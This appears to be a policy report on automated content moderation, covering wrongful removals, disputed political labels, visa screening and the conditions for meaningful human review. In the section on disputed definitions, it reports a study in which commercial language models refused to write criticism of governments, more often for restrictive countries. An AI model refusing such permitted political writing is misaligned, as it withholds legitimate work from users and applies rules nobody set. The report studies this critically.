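Platforms often apply a rule against selling prescription drugs to posts about abortion pills. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, collected reports of removals and found that most of the posts it reviewed gave factual information and broke no stated policy (EFF, 2025). One contributor, Lauren Kahre, had such a post removed even though Meta had said it allows guidance on legal access to medicines, Pinsof (2025) reports. Meta also removed a post by the abortion-rights group Reproaction that linked to information about self-managed abortion, and barred the group from live video and advertising for a month, according to The 19th (2025).

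Each post was labeled as selling drugs when it only discussed them. The same confusion of subject and purpose can lead to a police report, as happened to a father who photographed his son for a doctor.

The pattern extends beyond abortion. *'임신·자궁'이 민감한 단어* (Kim, 2026) summarises a BBC report in which the UK charity Eve Appeal said Instagram had removed an anatomical drawing it used to explain vulval cancer. A fertility-testing company said Meta had taken down a video about endometriosis as "political content". Meta didn't comment on these cases but said it allows women's health content and is consulting health groups. The campaign group CensHERship found that 96% of nearly 200 people and organisations in the field had faced some restriction. People with a complaint are more likely to answer such a survey, so the figure is weak evidence of how likely the average post is to be restricted.

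In July 2026, the Oversight Board took up the problem in a case about an Instagram video on prescription drugs in pregnancy and childbirth, and it decided the case on 29 October. Pinsof and York had told the Board in *Prescription Drugs in Pregnancy and Childbirth* (2026) that such over-enforcement was "rampant". Meta has good reason to stop people selling prescription drugs to strangers, and sellers may well disguise an offer as advice. But an offer usually includes a price, a way to pay or a request to get in touch. A system that checked for those signs and sent posts without them to a reviewer would remove fewer factual posts.

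### The BMJ's dispute over "missing context"

A classifier flagged the breast cancer posts, but people were responsible for the label on an article in The BMJ, a medical journal. On 2 November 2021 the journal published an investigation into Ventavia, a contractor that ran some sites of Pfizer's covid-19 vaccine trial. A former employee had supplied documents that raised concerns about the data's integrity. From 10 November, readers who tried to share the article on Facebook saw a warning that linked to a fact check by Lead Stories, a company Meta paid to check viral content.

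The BMJ's *Editors ask Mark Zuckerberg to correct errors* called the fact check "inaccurate, incompetent and irresponsible". It said the check identified no factual error in the article, yet had "hoax-alert" in its web address. Miller (2021), in *Lead Stories' Response To BMJ Open Letter*, replied that the article was rated "Missing Context", which can apply to true content, rather than "False". The reply added that the allegations concerned only 3 of the trial's 153 sites, that the headline didn't say so, and that opponents of vaccination were sharing the article as proof that the whole trial was fraudulent.

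Both sides had a point, since an accurate article can have a headline that misleads people who read no further, and a warning about the headline is not evidence against the article. But Facebook ignored that distinction when it told administrators of groups where members had shared the article that there was "partly false information in your group", according to *Viral Suppression*. Lead Stories had a separate rating for partly false content and had not applied it to the article.

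The editors then found no one who would resolve the dispute. Lead Stories refused to change its rating and told them that Facebook controlled the wording of the warnings, the New Statesman reports. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not answer their letter. The warning readers saw was a stronger accusation than the careful human judgement behind it, and the people who made that judgement could not correct the wording.

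## Political labels: terrorism, hate and misinformation

In the BMJ dispute, both sides knew what the article said but disagreed about whether it was misleading. Such disagreements are routine with labels for terrorism, hate and misinformation, because political opponents also argue about what those words cover.

### Definitions that people dispute

Political opponents may well disagree about whether a post supports terrorism, even though they would get the same result from an exact hash check. UN members have been negotiating a general treaty on terrorism since 2000 and still haven't agreed on a definition. The United States and the EU list Hamas as a terrorist organisation, while Turkey's president has called it a liberation group. A label that treats praise for Hamas as support for terrorism is therefore correct by the American list but wrong in the Turkish president's view.

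Hate labels raise the same difficulty. The US government uses a definition of antisemitism that gives as one example "claiming that the existence of a State of Israel is a racist endeavor". Supporters of the definition think this claim denies Jews a right that other peoples have. Critics think it is an opinion about a state, which people should be free to hold.

The accepted view of what counts as misinformation can change. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that covid-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, as US intelligence agencies were looking again at whether the virus had come from a laboratory.

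Many cases are clear. A post that gives the wrong date for an election is false whatever the reader's politics, and few people would object if a platform labelled an Islamic State execution video as terrorist propaganda. Disputed posts are fewer, but they cover much of what people most want to argue about.

Someone still has to decide what these labels cover. The Intercept (2024) profiled Hannah Byrne, who spent two years on the Meta team that writes policy on terrorism and dangerous organisations and later became an opponent of the company. Language models may also apply rules that no policy team wrote. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries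 that restrict it, although every request came from Australia. The study tested what models would write, so it doesn't show whether they would also flag more criticism of repressive governments when moderating posts.

### Should officials give these labels any weight?

Critics can make a general argument that police, border officers and other officials should give such labels no weight at all. People who accept democratic politics disagree about what counts as terrorism, hate or misinformation, so software that applies those words has to adopt somebody's definition, whether it comes from a written policy, a list or a set of examples. An official who acts on a label without checking it enforces that definition. Critics would add that officials should penalise political expression only under definitions that lawmakers adopted openly and that courts can examine.

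Most of this argument is persuasive. Fasching and Lelkes found large differences among seven systems scoring the same hateful sentences, so an agency that buys a tool does adopt its supplier's view of hate. Requiring a public definition is also an ordinary principle of criminal law. But the conclusion is too broad, because the argument only rules out acting on a label without checking it. An official who uses the label as a reason to read the post, and then applies the law to it, is not enforcing anyone else's definition.

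Defenders can also point out that some definitions are public. The EU's 2017 directive on terrorism, for example, lists acts such as killing and hostage-taking and requires a particular aim, such as seriously intimidating a population. If software used that text to label posts, a user or a judge could compare the label with the law. That would be a real improvement on a secret rule, but a public definition can be good enough for spotting a trend and still be too loose for deciding what happens to one person. Kenneth Stern, the lead drafter of the antisemitism definition, wrote it mainly so that people collecting data on antisemitism in Europe would count the same things, and he has repeatedly objected to its use to punish protected political speech.

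The harm done by incitement left online is a further reason to act on labels quickly. The OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Rollback Leads to Surge in Online Abuse* (2026) reports a finding by a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, that abusive comments aimed at US lawmakers tripled after Meta cut back its automated moderation in early 2025. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of Meta's change from that of a worsening political climate, and the count depends on how the group defines abuse. Still, threats can frighten people out of public life while a platform waits for a reviewer, which is a good reason for the platform to hide a post first and review it soon afterwards. It is a much weaker reason for an official to punish the post's author without reading the post.

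### Arabic and Palestinian content

The best-known evidence of error in these categories comes from documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen took from Facebook. News reports in 2021 said that the company's software for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time. This presumably means that 77% of the Arabic posts the software deleted were non-violent, which would be a precision of 23%, since the software can't plausibly have deleted 77% of all non-violent Arabic posts. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) still begins its case for stronger accountability with this leak.

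In 2022 the consultancy BSR published a review of Meta's conduct during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. Meta had commissioned it on the Oversight Board's recommendation. BSR found that Meta had removed too much Arabic content relative to Hebrew and had left up too much harmful Hebrew content. It found no intentional bias, but found several ways Meta's policies and practices had treated Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users worse.

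Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so its software searched Arabic posts more thoroughly. Some Arabic posts went to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. Meta's list of banned organisations drew on US terrorism designations, which include Hamas, the group that governed Gaza, so Palestinians were more likely than Israelis to break the rule when discussing their own politics. A contractor's employee, working from a US Treasury list that named the Al-Aqsa Brigades, blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa. Al-Aqsa is also the name of one of Islam's holiest mosques, and posts about it disappeared from the hashtag's search results during clashes there.

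Meta has since added a Hebrew classifier and replaced much of its older software, so these findings can't show how often its current systems err on Arabic. They still show that a company can treat two groups unequally without meaning to. Even a perfectly accurate classifier would not have corrected the effect of the US designations, because that effect came from the policy itself.

### Wrongful removals at political moments in 2026

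Meta's staff warned of political consequences as the company replaced reviewers with AI during 2026. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting from November, says groups that monitor online censorship saw restrictions surge around important political events in Brazil, the EU, Turkey and the United States. One of them, Repro Uncensored, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many a month. However, the group can only count the cases it learns of, and it may have received more reports as it became better known. Its total also doesn't show how many of the accounts had broken a rule.

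Meta replied that everyone is subject to the same rules and that "any claims of enforcement based on political affiliation or advocacy are baseless", Harrison Dupré reports. This answers a charge of deliberate bias, but the BSR review showed that the same rules can still have unequal effects. Meta's figure of 13% fewer mistakes on average does not show whose posts the remaining mistakes affect.

Three disputes that autumn involved election campaigns or political movements, and Meta blamed errors in its systems each time. In Brazil, President Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court on 10 October that Meta was restricting the sharing of some of his posts. It also said that Meta's translation tool had changed "future prisoner" to "future president" in a comment about his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged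 that Lula's accounts faced restrictions that Bolsonaro's did not. Bolsonaro's campaign later said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. The court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or face a daily fine of about $98,000, and then gave it 24 hours to prove it had restricted neither candidate (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*).

Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors varied by candidate and that this undermined Meta's explanation. Accidental errors would also rarely fall equally on two campaigns, which weakens that inference. A court would need to know how many posts each campaign published, how many Meta restricted and why. Meta had not fully explained how its AI tool treated content about each candidate, according to the prosecutors, so outsiders couldn't make the comparison. Lula won the runoff on 25 October with 51.8% of valid votes,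 and by early November the court had not decided whether to fine Meta.

In the United States, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest coalition, on 17 October, during a national day of action to encourage early voting. The account was down for about 90 minutes, and its administrators couldn't get back in for several hours. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, which a successful protest also produces. The next day it said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. Neither explanation involves a political label, but a system that looks for spam or intruders can silence a movement as effectively as one that looks for extremism.

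A successful appeal the next day would have been little use to No Kings. Meta told the Brazilian court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Review that fast would have been a useful safeguard, but Meta can offer it to only a small number of accounts, and those belong to the people already best able to get a company's attention.

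Some Meta employees suggested that opaque AI systems could help conceal contentious decisions. A company can call any removal a technical error, and outsiders need records of which system acted and on what signal to tell whether the removal was deliberate.

### Screening visa holders in the United States

Governments also apply political labels directly to people. Since 2025 the US government has examined the social media of foreign students and other visa holders for what it regards as hostile views. The most detailed account is the *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) that the United Auto Workers (UAW) and two other unions filed against the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Its claims are allegations, although many rest on official cables, testimony and public statements.

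According to the complaint, a programme called "Catch and Revoke" includes AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts. DHS analysts search for disfavoured views and pass some of their reports to the State Department. Officials there, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, consider whether to revoke the person's visa. Immigration agents can then arrest the person and begin deportation. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project says that DHS also set up a "Tiger Team" of analysts to compile facts about each speaker.

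If this account is right, the software formally only prompts a review, and people make every decision that follows. The unions object mainly to the test those people apply. Under guidance from March 2026, immigration officers are to treat "anti-American" and "antisemitic" activity as "overwhelmingly negative" when someone applies for permanent residence. One of the guidance's examples is a post reading "Stop Israeli Terror in Palestine". A careful reviewer following the guidance would still count that post against its author, so better human review would not solve the problem.

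The government argues that a visa is a privilege and that it may exclude foreigners who endanger Americans or support terrorism. According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge finds Trump officials unlawfully targeted noncitizens for deportation over Gaza protests*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio relies on the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952, which allows deportation if someone's presence could have serious foreign policy consequences. But that provision protects beliefs and statements that would be lawful in the United States, unless the secretary personally determines that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake. Congress therefore required a judgement about the individual, which a label cannot provide. The State Department also revokes visas under a broader power that gives it more discretion.

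Courts have so far been sceptical of the government's position. On 22 January 2026 a federal court in Massachusetts declared that the policy of deporting people for pro-Palestinian advocacy violated the First Amendment. It ordered the government to stop arresting and deporting members of two scholarly associations for such advocacy, according to the AAUP's *Landmark Ruling Blocks Ideological Deportation Policy Targeting Pro-Palestine Scholars*. The case was before an appeals court in August, according to the ACLU of Maine's *AAUP v. Rubio*.

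The government argued that the unions had not suffered the kind of injury that would entitle them to sue. EFF (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge generally assumes that the alleged facts are true, so the ruling doesn't establish how the surveillance works or how often its software is wrong.

The unions' evidence of injury is a survey of their members. Among those who knew of the programme, over 60% of UAW respondents and over 30% of respondents from the communications workers' union said they had changed what they did on social media, according to EFF, whose lawyers represent the unions. Among respondents who were not US citizens, the figures were above 80% and 40%. People who had changed their behaviour may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. Even so, the survey is evidence of a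 weakness in the defence that a label only prompts an official to look, because the search itself can stop people from speaking when they fear what the official might do next.

### From sorting posts to judging people

A moderator decides whether other people should see a post, while an immigration officer wants to learn about the person who posted it. Suppose a user shares a terrorist group's video to condemn it. A platform may reasonably remove the video, because each copy spreads the propaganda whatever the user intended. An officer who then treats the removal as a sign of sympathy for terrorism would be accusing the user falsely.

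The base rate is also far lower when a system judges whether people are dangerous than when it judges posts. The unions say that the government's systems can process the online activity of all 55 million US visa holders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 550 of them are planning violence. A system that flagged 90% of these and just 0.1% of everyone else would flag 495 people who were planning violence and about 55,000 who were not, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged people would be dangerous.

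Loyalty is even harder to judge, because there may never be a right answer to compare the label with. Later events can show whether software was right to predict an attack, but not whether a student who criticised American policy was loyal. An agency can measure only how often the software's labels match its officials' judgments, and they would match most often if the software reproduced the officials' prejudices.

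Police in China's Xinjiang region have used even exact file matching to apply political labels. In 2023 Human Rights Watch analysed a police list of more than 50,000 files that the authorities considered violent or terrorist. Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, police in Urumqi, the regional capital, had searched about 1.2 million phones and found listed files on some 1,400 of them. A match could lead to interrogation. Human Rights Watch found that more than half of the matching files appeared to be common religious material, such as readings from the Quran. The software may have identified every file correctly, but the authorities had put scripture on a list of terrorist material, and the hash matches made that political choice look technically precise.

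### Are misinformation labels censorship?

US conservatives object mainly to misinformation labels on lawful opinion. They can point to Facebook's reversal on the origin of covid-19, and to its decision in October 2020 to limit the spread of a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop while fact-checkers reviewed it. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2024 that Facebook shouldn't have limited the story's spread. Some people have also sued for defamation over fact-check labels.

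Mohsen Mosleh, David Rand and colleagues reported in Nature in 2024 that Twitter users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag before the 2020 election were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended afterwards as users who had shared a pro-Biden one. But the first group had also shared many more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people, or Republicans alone, rated the sites. A politically neutral rule could therefore have produced the gap in suspensions. The study doesn't prove that Twitter's rules were neutral, because a platform can favour one side by choosing which falsehoods to act on.

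Defenders of fact-checking add that much of what it catches is not political. One critic quoted in Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* says a large share is probably spam and clickbait. Labels also leave the post up, so readers can see both the claim and the objection. That defence is weaker if the platform also shows the post to fewer people, as Meta did with posts that fact-checkers rated false.

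Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025 and replaced it with Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections. A note carries no penalty and doesn't affect how far a post spreads, so the change addresses much of the conservative complaint. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group, says that Meta's platforms still suppress speech, and cites its own database of cases. Like Repro Uncensored's count, such a database can show that removals happen, but not how often or whether one side has more posts removed.

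The notes reach far fewer posts than fact-checks did. *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that users published about 900 notes in the first six months in the United States, while Meta put fact-check warnings on roughly 35 million Facebook posts in the EU over a similar period. The comparison exaggerates the difference in human effort, because Meta's software copies one fact-check onto many similar posts. Notes can also be slow to appear. Research on X, which uses the same approach, found that a note takes 15 hours to appear on average, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience.

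Community Notes also relies on users' disagreements reflecting their politics. Its algorithm looks for notes that people who usually disagree find helpful, and it infers who disagrees from their past ratings. In some countries, Jahangir explains, these divisions might reflect taste in memes or support for a popular footballer more than political differences. The Oversight Board advised particular caution in repressive states, in conflict zones and before major elections.

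The political dispute now affects the people who do the labelling. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026) traces the dispute to 2020, when President Trump issued an order against "selective censorship" after a platform fact-checked his post about postal voting. In May 2025 Secretary of State Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners responsible for censoring Americans. That December, officials told consular staff to check skilled-worker visa applicants' work histories and LinkedIn profiles for jobs in fact-checking, content moderation or trust and safety, and to pursue a finding of ineligibility if they found any. The government also barred five people from the country, including Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate and was already a lawful permanent resident.

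Supporters of the policy can argue that foreign officials who threaten American platforms with fines limit what Americans may read. Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner and another of the five, had warned X's owner of penalties if the platform did not curb illegal content. But the policy also applied to researchers and campaigners who had no power to fine anyone, and the instructions to consular staff treated a person's occupation as evidence of censorship. On 14 July 2026 the court suspended the policy, finding that it probably penalised people for their viewpoint. The ruling is preliminary, so the government could still win the case.

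## What makes human review meaningful

Companies often defend an automated decision by saying that a person checked it. Uber did so in Amsterdam, where drivers sued after the company permanently closed their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its software only flagged possible fraud. A specialist team then investigated, and two of its members had to agree before Uber closed an account. The court of first instance accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq.

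In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in the case of three of the four drivers. It found that the checks were little more than "a purely symbolic act", reports Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' lawyer. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber's internal rules told the team to look beyond the software's findings, but Uber didn't show how its staff had influenced these decisions. The judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, they also had no examples or figures for cases in which talking to the team had settled whether a driver's account stayed closed. The three decisions therefore counted as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account.

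The ruling depended on evidence, so a company with the same procedure and better records might have won. An interview also proves less than one might infer from the court's reasoning. It shows that someone listened to the driver, but that person may have had no power to change the outcome.

### The conditions one by one

Review is *meaningful* if the reviewer could reach a different result and would do so when the facts called for it. The core of this test comes from 2018 EU data protection guidelines, under which the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, as *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses almost the same words in its guidance on AI. Neither the EU guidelines nor the ICO guidance was written for harm labels, so some of the conditions need more detail.

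The reviewer needs *power* over the consequence as well as the label. A moderator who can withdraw the label "child exploitation" also needs to be able to reopen the account. In the BMJ dispute, the fact-checkers controlled their rating but not the warning that Facebook attached to it.

The *competence* a reviewer needs depends on the label, and may include knowledge of a dialect, criminal law or medicine. In May 2023 a Pakistani politician told parliament that public officials, including himself, should be sacrificed and hanged. Meta's software flagged a news video of the speech 45 times as possible incitement. Two human reviewers disagreed about whether it broke the rules, so Meta's specialists decided. They left the video up, and the Oversight Board later agreed. Lack of knowledge can also make a reviewer miss a violation. CyberWell (2026), a group that monitors online antisemitism, describes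 an Instagram video in which a juice box emoji stood for Jews. A fluent English speaker who didn't know the code could honestly judge the video harmless.

The reviewer also needs *information*, including the user's explanation. The EU guidelines call for reviewers to thoroughly assess all the relevant data and anything the person adds. Gathering this information reduces the user's privacy, because the context is often in messages and photographs that the software never flagged. Asking the user first is less intrusive than searching the account, and the user may know which message explains a flagged picture.

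Neither regulator says how much time a review should take, but nobody can assess all the relevant data in a few seconds. *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman, Verfassungsblog, 2024) points out that moderators must meet demanding quotas that leave no room for nuanced consideration. A company that sets such a quota in effect limits how carefully its reviewers can assess each case.

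*Independence* means that the reviewer forms a judgement instead of adopting the software's. The ICO says that reviewers should weigh up and interpret a system's recommendation. If they routinely agree with it and can't show that they have genuinely assessed it, their decisions may count as solely automated. Frequent agreement alone doesn't show a problem, since reviewers should confirm correct labels. But if 20% of the labels in a queue are wrong, a careful reviewer should overturn about that share, and one who overturns 1% is missing nearly all the mistakes. On appeal, independence also requires a new reviewer. The Oversight Board recommended in October 2025 that Meta stop reviewers from judging appeals against their own decisions, according to SMEX, a digital rights group working in Lebanon and the wider region.

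Finally, the reviewer should *record reasons*. Metikoš reports that in the case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the Amsterdam judges held that a person must receive enough information to understand why the company made its decision. A record also helps the company, as the Uber ruling shows, because without one it may be unable to prove that any review took place. A useful record would state what the reviewer looked at, which rule applied and why the user's explanation did or didn't change the result. It can be short, since even two sentences would have told most of the users described in this report more than they learned.

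Meeting all these conditions can't rescue a bad rule, such as the US immigration guidance on "anti-American" posts.

### The father whom Google reported

In August 2022, The New York Times reported on a San Francisco father it called Mark. In February 2021, his toddler son had a painful genital infection, and a nurse asked for photos before a video consultation. Mark took them on his phone, which copied them to his Google account. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the boy recovered.

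Two days after Mark took the photographs, Google disabled his account for "harmful content" that might be illegal. He lost his email, his contacts, years of family pictures and his phone number, which Google also supplied. He appealed and described the infection. Google rejected the appeal a few days later without explanation. It had also reported him, and the San Francisco police used a warrant to obtain his searches, location history, messages and files. Their investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. Mark sent Google the police report, but the account stayed closed.

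Google says a person reviews newly detected images before it acts, so the software did not act alone. As far as outsiders can tell, the reviewers also had the power to clear him. But the review did not meet several other conditions.

The clearest failure was that the first reviewer saw a photograph of a child's genitals without the nurse's request or the doctor's reply. The police saw the same photograph with the rest of the account's contents and reached the opposite conclusion. Google said it follows US law in defining child sexual abuse material, so it can't easily attribute the difference to a stricter rule of its own. A second father, in Houston, had almost the same experience that month. The police there cleared him after he showed them his messages with the paediatrician, which suggests that a reviewer would have needed little extra context.

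Mark was able to give his side on appeal, but Google's answer contained no reasons and no sign that anyone had considered it. A Google manager told the newspaper more than Mark had learned, saying that reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs and had later found another worrying video in the account, of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark couldn't remember the video but thought it sounded like an innocent family moment.

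That explanation also raises doubts about the reviewers' competence. Google said its team consults paediatricians to help it recognise when users are seeking medical advice. But a photograph can be unclear, and an infection can hurt before it shows clearly, so a lack of visible redness is weak evidence against a medical purpose when the user says a doctor asked for the picture. The reviewers could have asked to see the doctor's message.

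Independence is harder to assess. Reviewers found the video while searching the account of someone they had already judged to be an offender, and a family video may look more sinister in that setting. Google hasn't published how long its staff spent on the case or whether someone new handled the appeal, so outsiders can't tell whether those conditions were met.

Google is reasonably worried that abusers would claim a medical purpose if the claim alone could save an account. Requiring some confirmation on appeal, such as a message from a clinic, would address most of this concern. By the time of Mark's last appeal, Google had better confirmation than that, a written finding by the police after a search of the whole account.

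### Must a person decide every complaint?

In the EU, Article 20(6) of the DSA requires platforms to have suitably qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints like Mark's, and platforms may not leave those decisions entirely to software. This could mean that a person has to take part in deciding each complaint (the case-by-case reading), or that software may decide individual complaints if qualified staff supervise the system as a whole (the systemic reading).

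Griffin and Stallman defend the systemic reading. They note that the word "supervision" allows for a high-level role, and that the DSA's preamble requires human review of complaint-handling systems rather than of complaints. The 2019 Copyright Directive offers some support for this reading. It expressly requires human review of decisions to block or remove uploads, so lawmakers could have used similar wording in the DSA if they had wanted human review of every complaint.

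Griffin and Stallman's main argument is practical. YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, and even the share that users contest could overwhelm any realistic workforce. Moderators already do stressful, badly paid work, often in poorer countries, and the DSA does almost nothing to protect them. Giving them more cases would probably produce more rubber-stamping. Griffin and Stallman would prefer a smaller, better-paid group of experts to examine representative samples, work out what triggers the mistakes and correct the system. If software keeps mislabeling news about terrorism as recruitment for it, one expert's correction could help thousands of users whose complaints no person reviews. Aswad and colleagues similarly recommend regular audits of how Meta's language models actually perform, with the results used in retraining.

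Supporters of the case-by-case reading can also cite the text. Article 20(6) applies to "decisions", and Article 20(5) requires platforms to send each complainant a reasoned decision. If supervising the system were enough, the ban on decisions made solely by automated means would add very little. Sampling alone also doesn't help a wronged user whose case isn't in the sample. Suppose 100,000 people complain, software wrongly rejects 5,000 of the complaints, and experts examine a sample of 1,000. They should find about 50 of the errors, and the other 4,950 users will benefit only if the company reruns their complaints through the corrected system.

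Another argument for human review is that it respects the person. An Italian court took this view in 2019, after an algorithm had assigned thousands of teachers to the wrong jobs. It held that software may assist an official but can never fully replace a person's inquiry and judgement (Biber, 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*). Griffin and Stallman find such arguments unconvincing in content moderation, because they doubt that having an exploited worker on the other side of the world glance at a post serves anyone's dignity.

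Their argument is reasonable for a hidden comment but much weaker for someone labelled a child abuser, as they accept. They argue that people who lose a whole account should generally be able to appeal to a human and communicate with that person, with narrow exceptions such as spam. The disagreement is therefore about the many cases in between, where people have posts removed or lose reach.

A platform that relied on the systemic reading of the DSA could still breach Article 22 of the GDPR if the decision significantly affected the user. In *Mekić*, the Amsterdam court refused to treat a restriction as a human decision merely because people had set the system's parameters. By the same logic, occasional checks on a sample wouldn't make the rejection of a particular appeal a human decision.

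The wording of Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act seems to favour having a person review each case, while the practical arguments favour having people supervise the system for minor decisions. Enarsson (2025) points out in *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised* that the EU's top court has not given clear guidance. She also finds that EU rules rarely state outright that moderation needs human judgement of context. Much of the responsibility falls on users, who have to know they can ask for human review and then do so.

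An appeal may achieve little if the form has no room for an explanation. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the DSA because Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. Meta disagreed and said that it had changed its appeals process to comply with the law. A preliminary finding doesn't settle whether Meta broke the law, because the company can contest it. But such a restriction would undermine human review under either reading of Article 20(6). A well-qualified reviewer who sees only the post that the software assessed will often have no reason to overturn its decision, and an expert who studies a sample of such appeals will also lack the user's explanation and evidence.

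### What the Oversight Board learned from 750 comments

The Oversight Board normally rules on single posts. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), decided on 4 June, was its first case about a permanently closed account. The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers and had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board agreed that Meta was right to close it.

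Human review had still worked badly for the journalist. Meta looked at the posts together only because she knew people who worked there. Staff removed a sexual insult after her first complaint but did not identify the two threats until a second review. The Board criticised the open-ended factors that reviewers apply in these cases, such as "user behavior and recent activity", and asked for a clearer framework that still leaves room for judgement. Better review would have protected the journalist as well as users who face a false accusation.

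The Board received more than 750 comments that met its terms, most of them from users who didn't understand why they had lost their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation content when they had never posted any. Others said that strangers had taken over their accounts, or that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The comments can't show how many bans were wrong, because people with a grievance are the most likely to write in, and the Board itself calls the evidence anecdotal. But when an appeal is rejected within moments, it suggests that nobody read it.

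The decision sets out five principles for Meta and other platforms:

1. Publish clear and complete rules on when an account can be closed.
2. Give users detailed reasons, including any part played by automation or a government request.
3. Share information between platforms about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence.
4. Provide fair appeals in which users can explain themselves in writing, with priority for human review in edge cases.
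5. Publish detailed figures on account closures.

Because the case was a pilot, the Board's principles are guidance rather than formal recommendations. On appeals, the Board observes that an appeal is not effective if the company runs the same decision through the same automated process. Yue's relabelling test supports this, since very few of a model's flags changed on a second run. The principle on sharing information carries a risk that the Board doesn't discuss. If a platform passes on a mistaken threat label, several companies may close the user's accounts, so a human reviewer should check the label before the platform shares it.

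How meaningful human review is depends heavily on who or what identifies the *edge cases*. If the software selects them by its own confidence scores, it will send uncertain cases to people and keep the rest, including mistakes made with high confidence. A photograph like Mark's could easily get a very high score, because it does show what the classifier was trained to find. The Board suggests letting users attach tags to an appeal, such as "it's news reporting" or "it's satire". A tag for medical images could have sent Mark's appeal to someone with the right training. Some users would tick any box that got them a human reviewer, so a platform might also ask for a sentence of explanation or a document.

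On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into language models in moderation. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asks for views on how to route content to human reviewers, how appeals should work and how to audit the systems. The Board will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system for a report to the whole industry. That access should let it ask better questions than outsiders can, but others can check its answers only if Meta allows it to publish the underlying results.

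Meta has promised that people will make the final decision on appeals against the loss of an account. This promise meets the condition of power, but it doesn't cover how much those people will see, how long they will have or whether they will start from the model's conclusion.

### The cost in time

The earlier example of one million posts shows how much time careful review takes. The classifier flagged 10,940 posts, of which 950 were harmful. At one minute each, one person could review them all in about 182 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. At ten minutes each, the review would take 1,823 hours, which is a year's work for one person and nearly two hours for every harmful post confirmed.

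A company with only 182 hours of review time can give each of 10,940 flags one minute, or it can give ten minutes each to 1,094 of them. One minute suits labels that anyone can check at a glance, such as a drawing mistaken for a photograph. For a threat that might be a joke, a minute may be too short to read the conversation, and proper reviews of the cases with the most at stake could be more useful than hurried confirmations of every flag.

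A more accurate classifier reduces the time needed for review. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless posts instead of 1%, it would produce 1,949 flags, and spending ten minutes on each would take about 325 hours. Accuracy is therefore worth improving even where people make the final decision, because every false alarm removed leaves reviewers more time for the remaining cases.

Some kinds of human review are not feasible on a large platform. Spending one minute on each of the 1.16 billion comments that YouTube removed in three months would take more than 40,000 full-time reviewers. Facebook had about 15,000 moderators worldwide when Griffin and Stallman wrote. If users complained about 1% of the YouTube removals, spending ten minutes on each complaint would still take over 4,000 people. Few of those users would think restoring a comment was worth that much effort.

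Closing accounts is different because it happens far less often. Google suspended about 270,000 accounts over child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2022. Reviewing each for ten minutes would have taken 45,000 hours, or about 50 full-time reviewers over the six months. Spending an hour on each would have required about 300 reviewers. The actual cost would be higher, because reviewers would also have to examine accounts they later cleared, and the work is distressing enough to require shorter shifts and psychological support. A company of Google's size could still afford it.

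### Which labels need review before action

Human review before a label takes effect is most justified when the consequence is hard to reverse and the label depends on facts outside the file. A newly detected image labelled as child abuse material meets both conditions if the service will close the account or report its owner. So does a "credible threat" or "support for terrorism" label that leads to a permanent ban, because a quotation, a joke and a real threat can use the same words. Early review is also important for labels that other companies or governments will act on, because the person who could most easily correct a mistake works at the service that made it.

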